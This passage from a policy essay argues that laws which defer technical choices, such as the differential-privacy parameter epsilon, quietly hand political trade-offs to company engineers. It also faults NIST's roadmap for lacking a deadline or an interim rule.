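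The case against deferral is that the choice often passes to companies without anyone noticing. Suppose a law requires differential privacy but doesn't set ε, which controls the strength of the protection. The bank in the earlier example used ε = 0.1, which protects people well. At ε = 10, one person's record can change the probability of a result by a factor of about 22,000, so people get hardly any protection. Both settings comply with the law, so an engineer decides how much privacy people get, probably without realising that this is a political decision. Guha and colleagues warn policymakers against assuming that private organisations can easily turn principles into neutral technical rules.

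Leaving the choice between conflicting goals to a regulator that must consult the public and explain its decisions is much better than leaving it to the company whose product is at issue. A law that defers the choice should specify who will make it, by when, and which goal prevails in the meantime, and should require published reasons. NIST's roadmap has no deadline and no interim rule, so each company settles the trade-offs itself while NIST works on its guidance.
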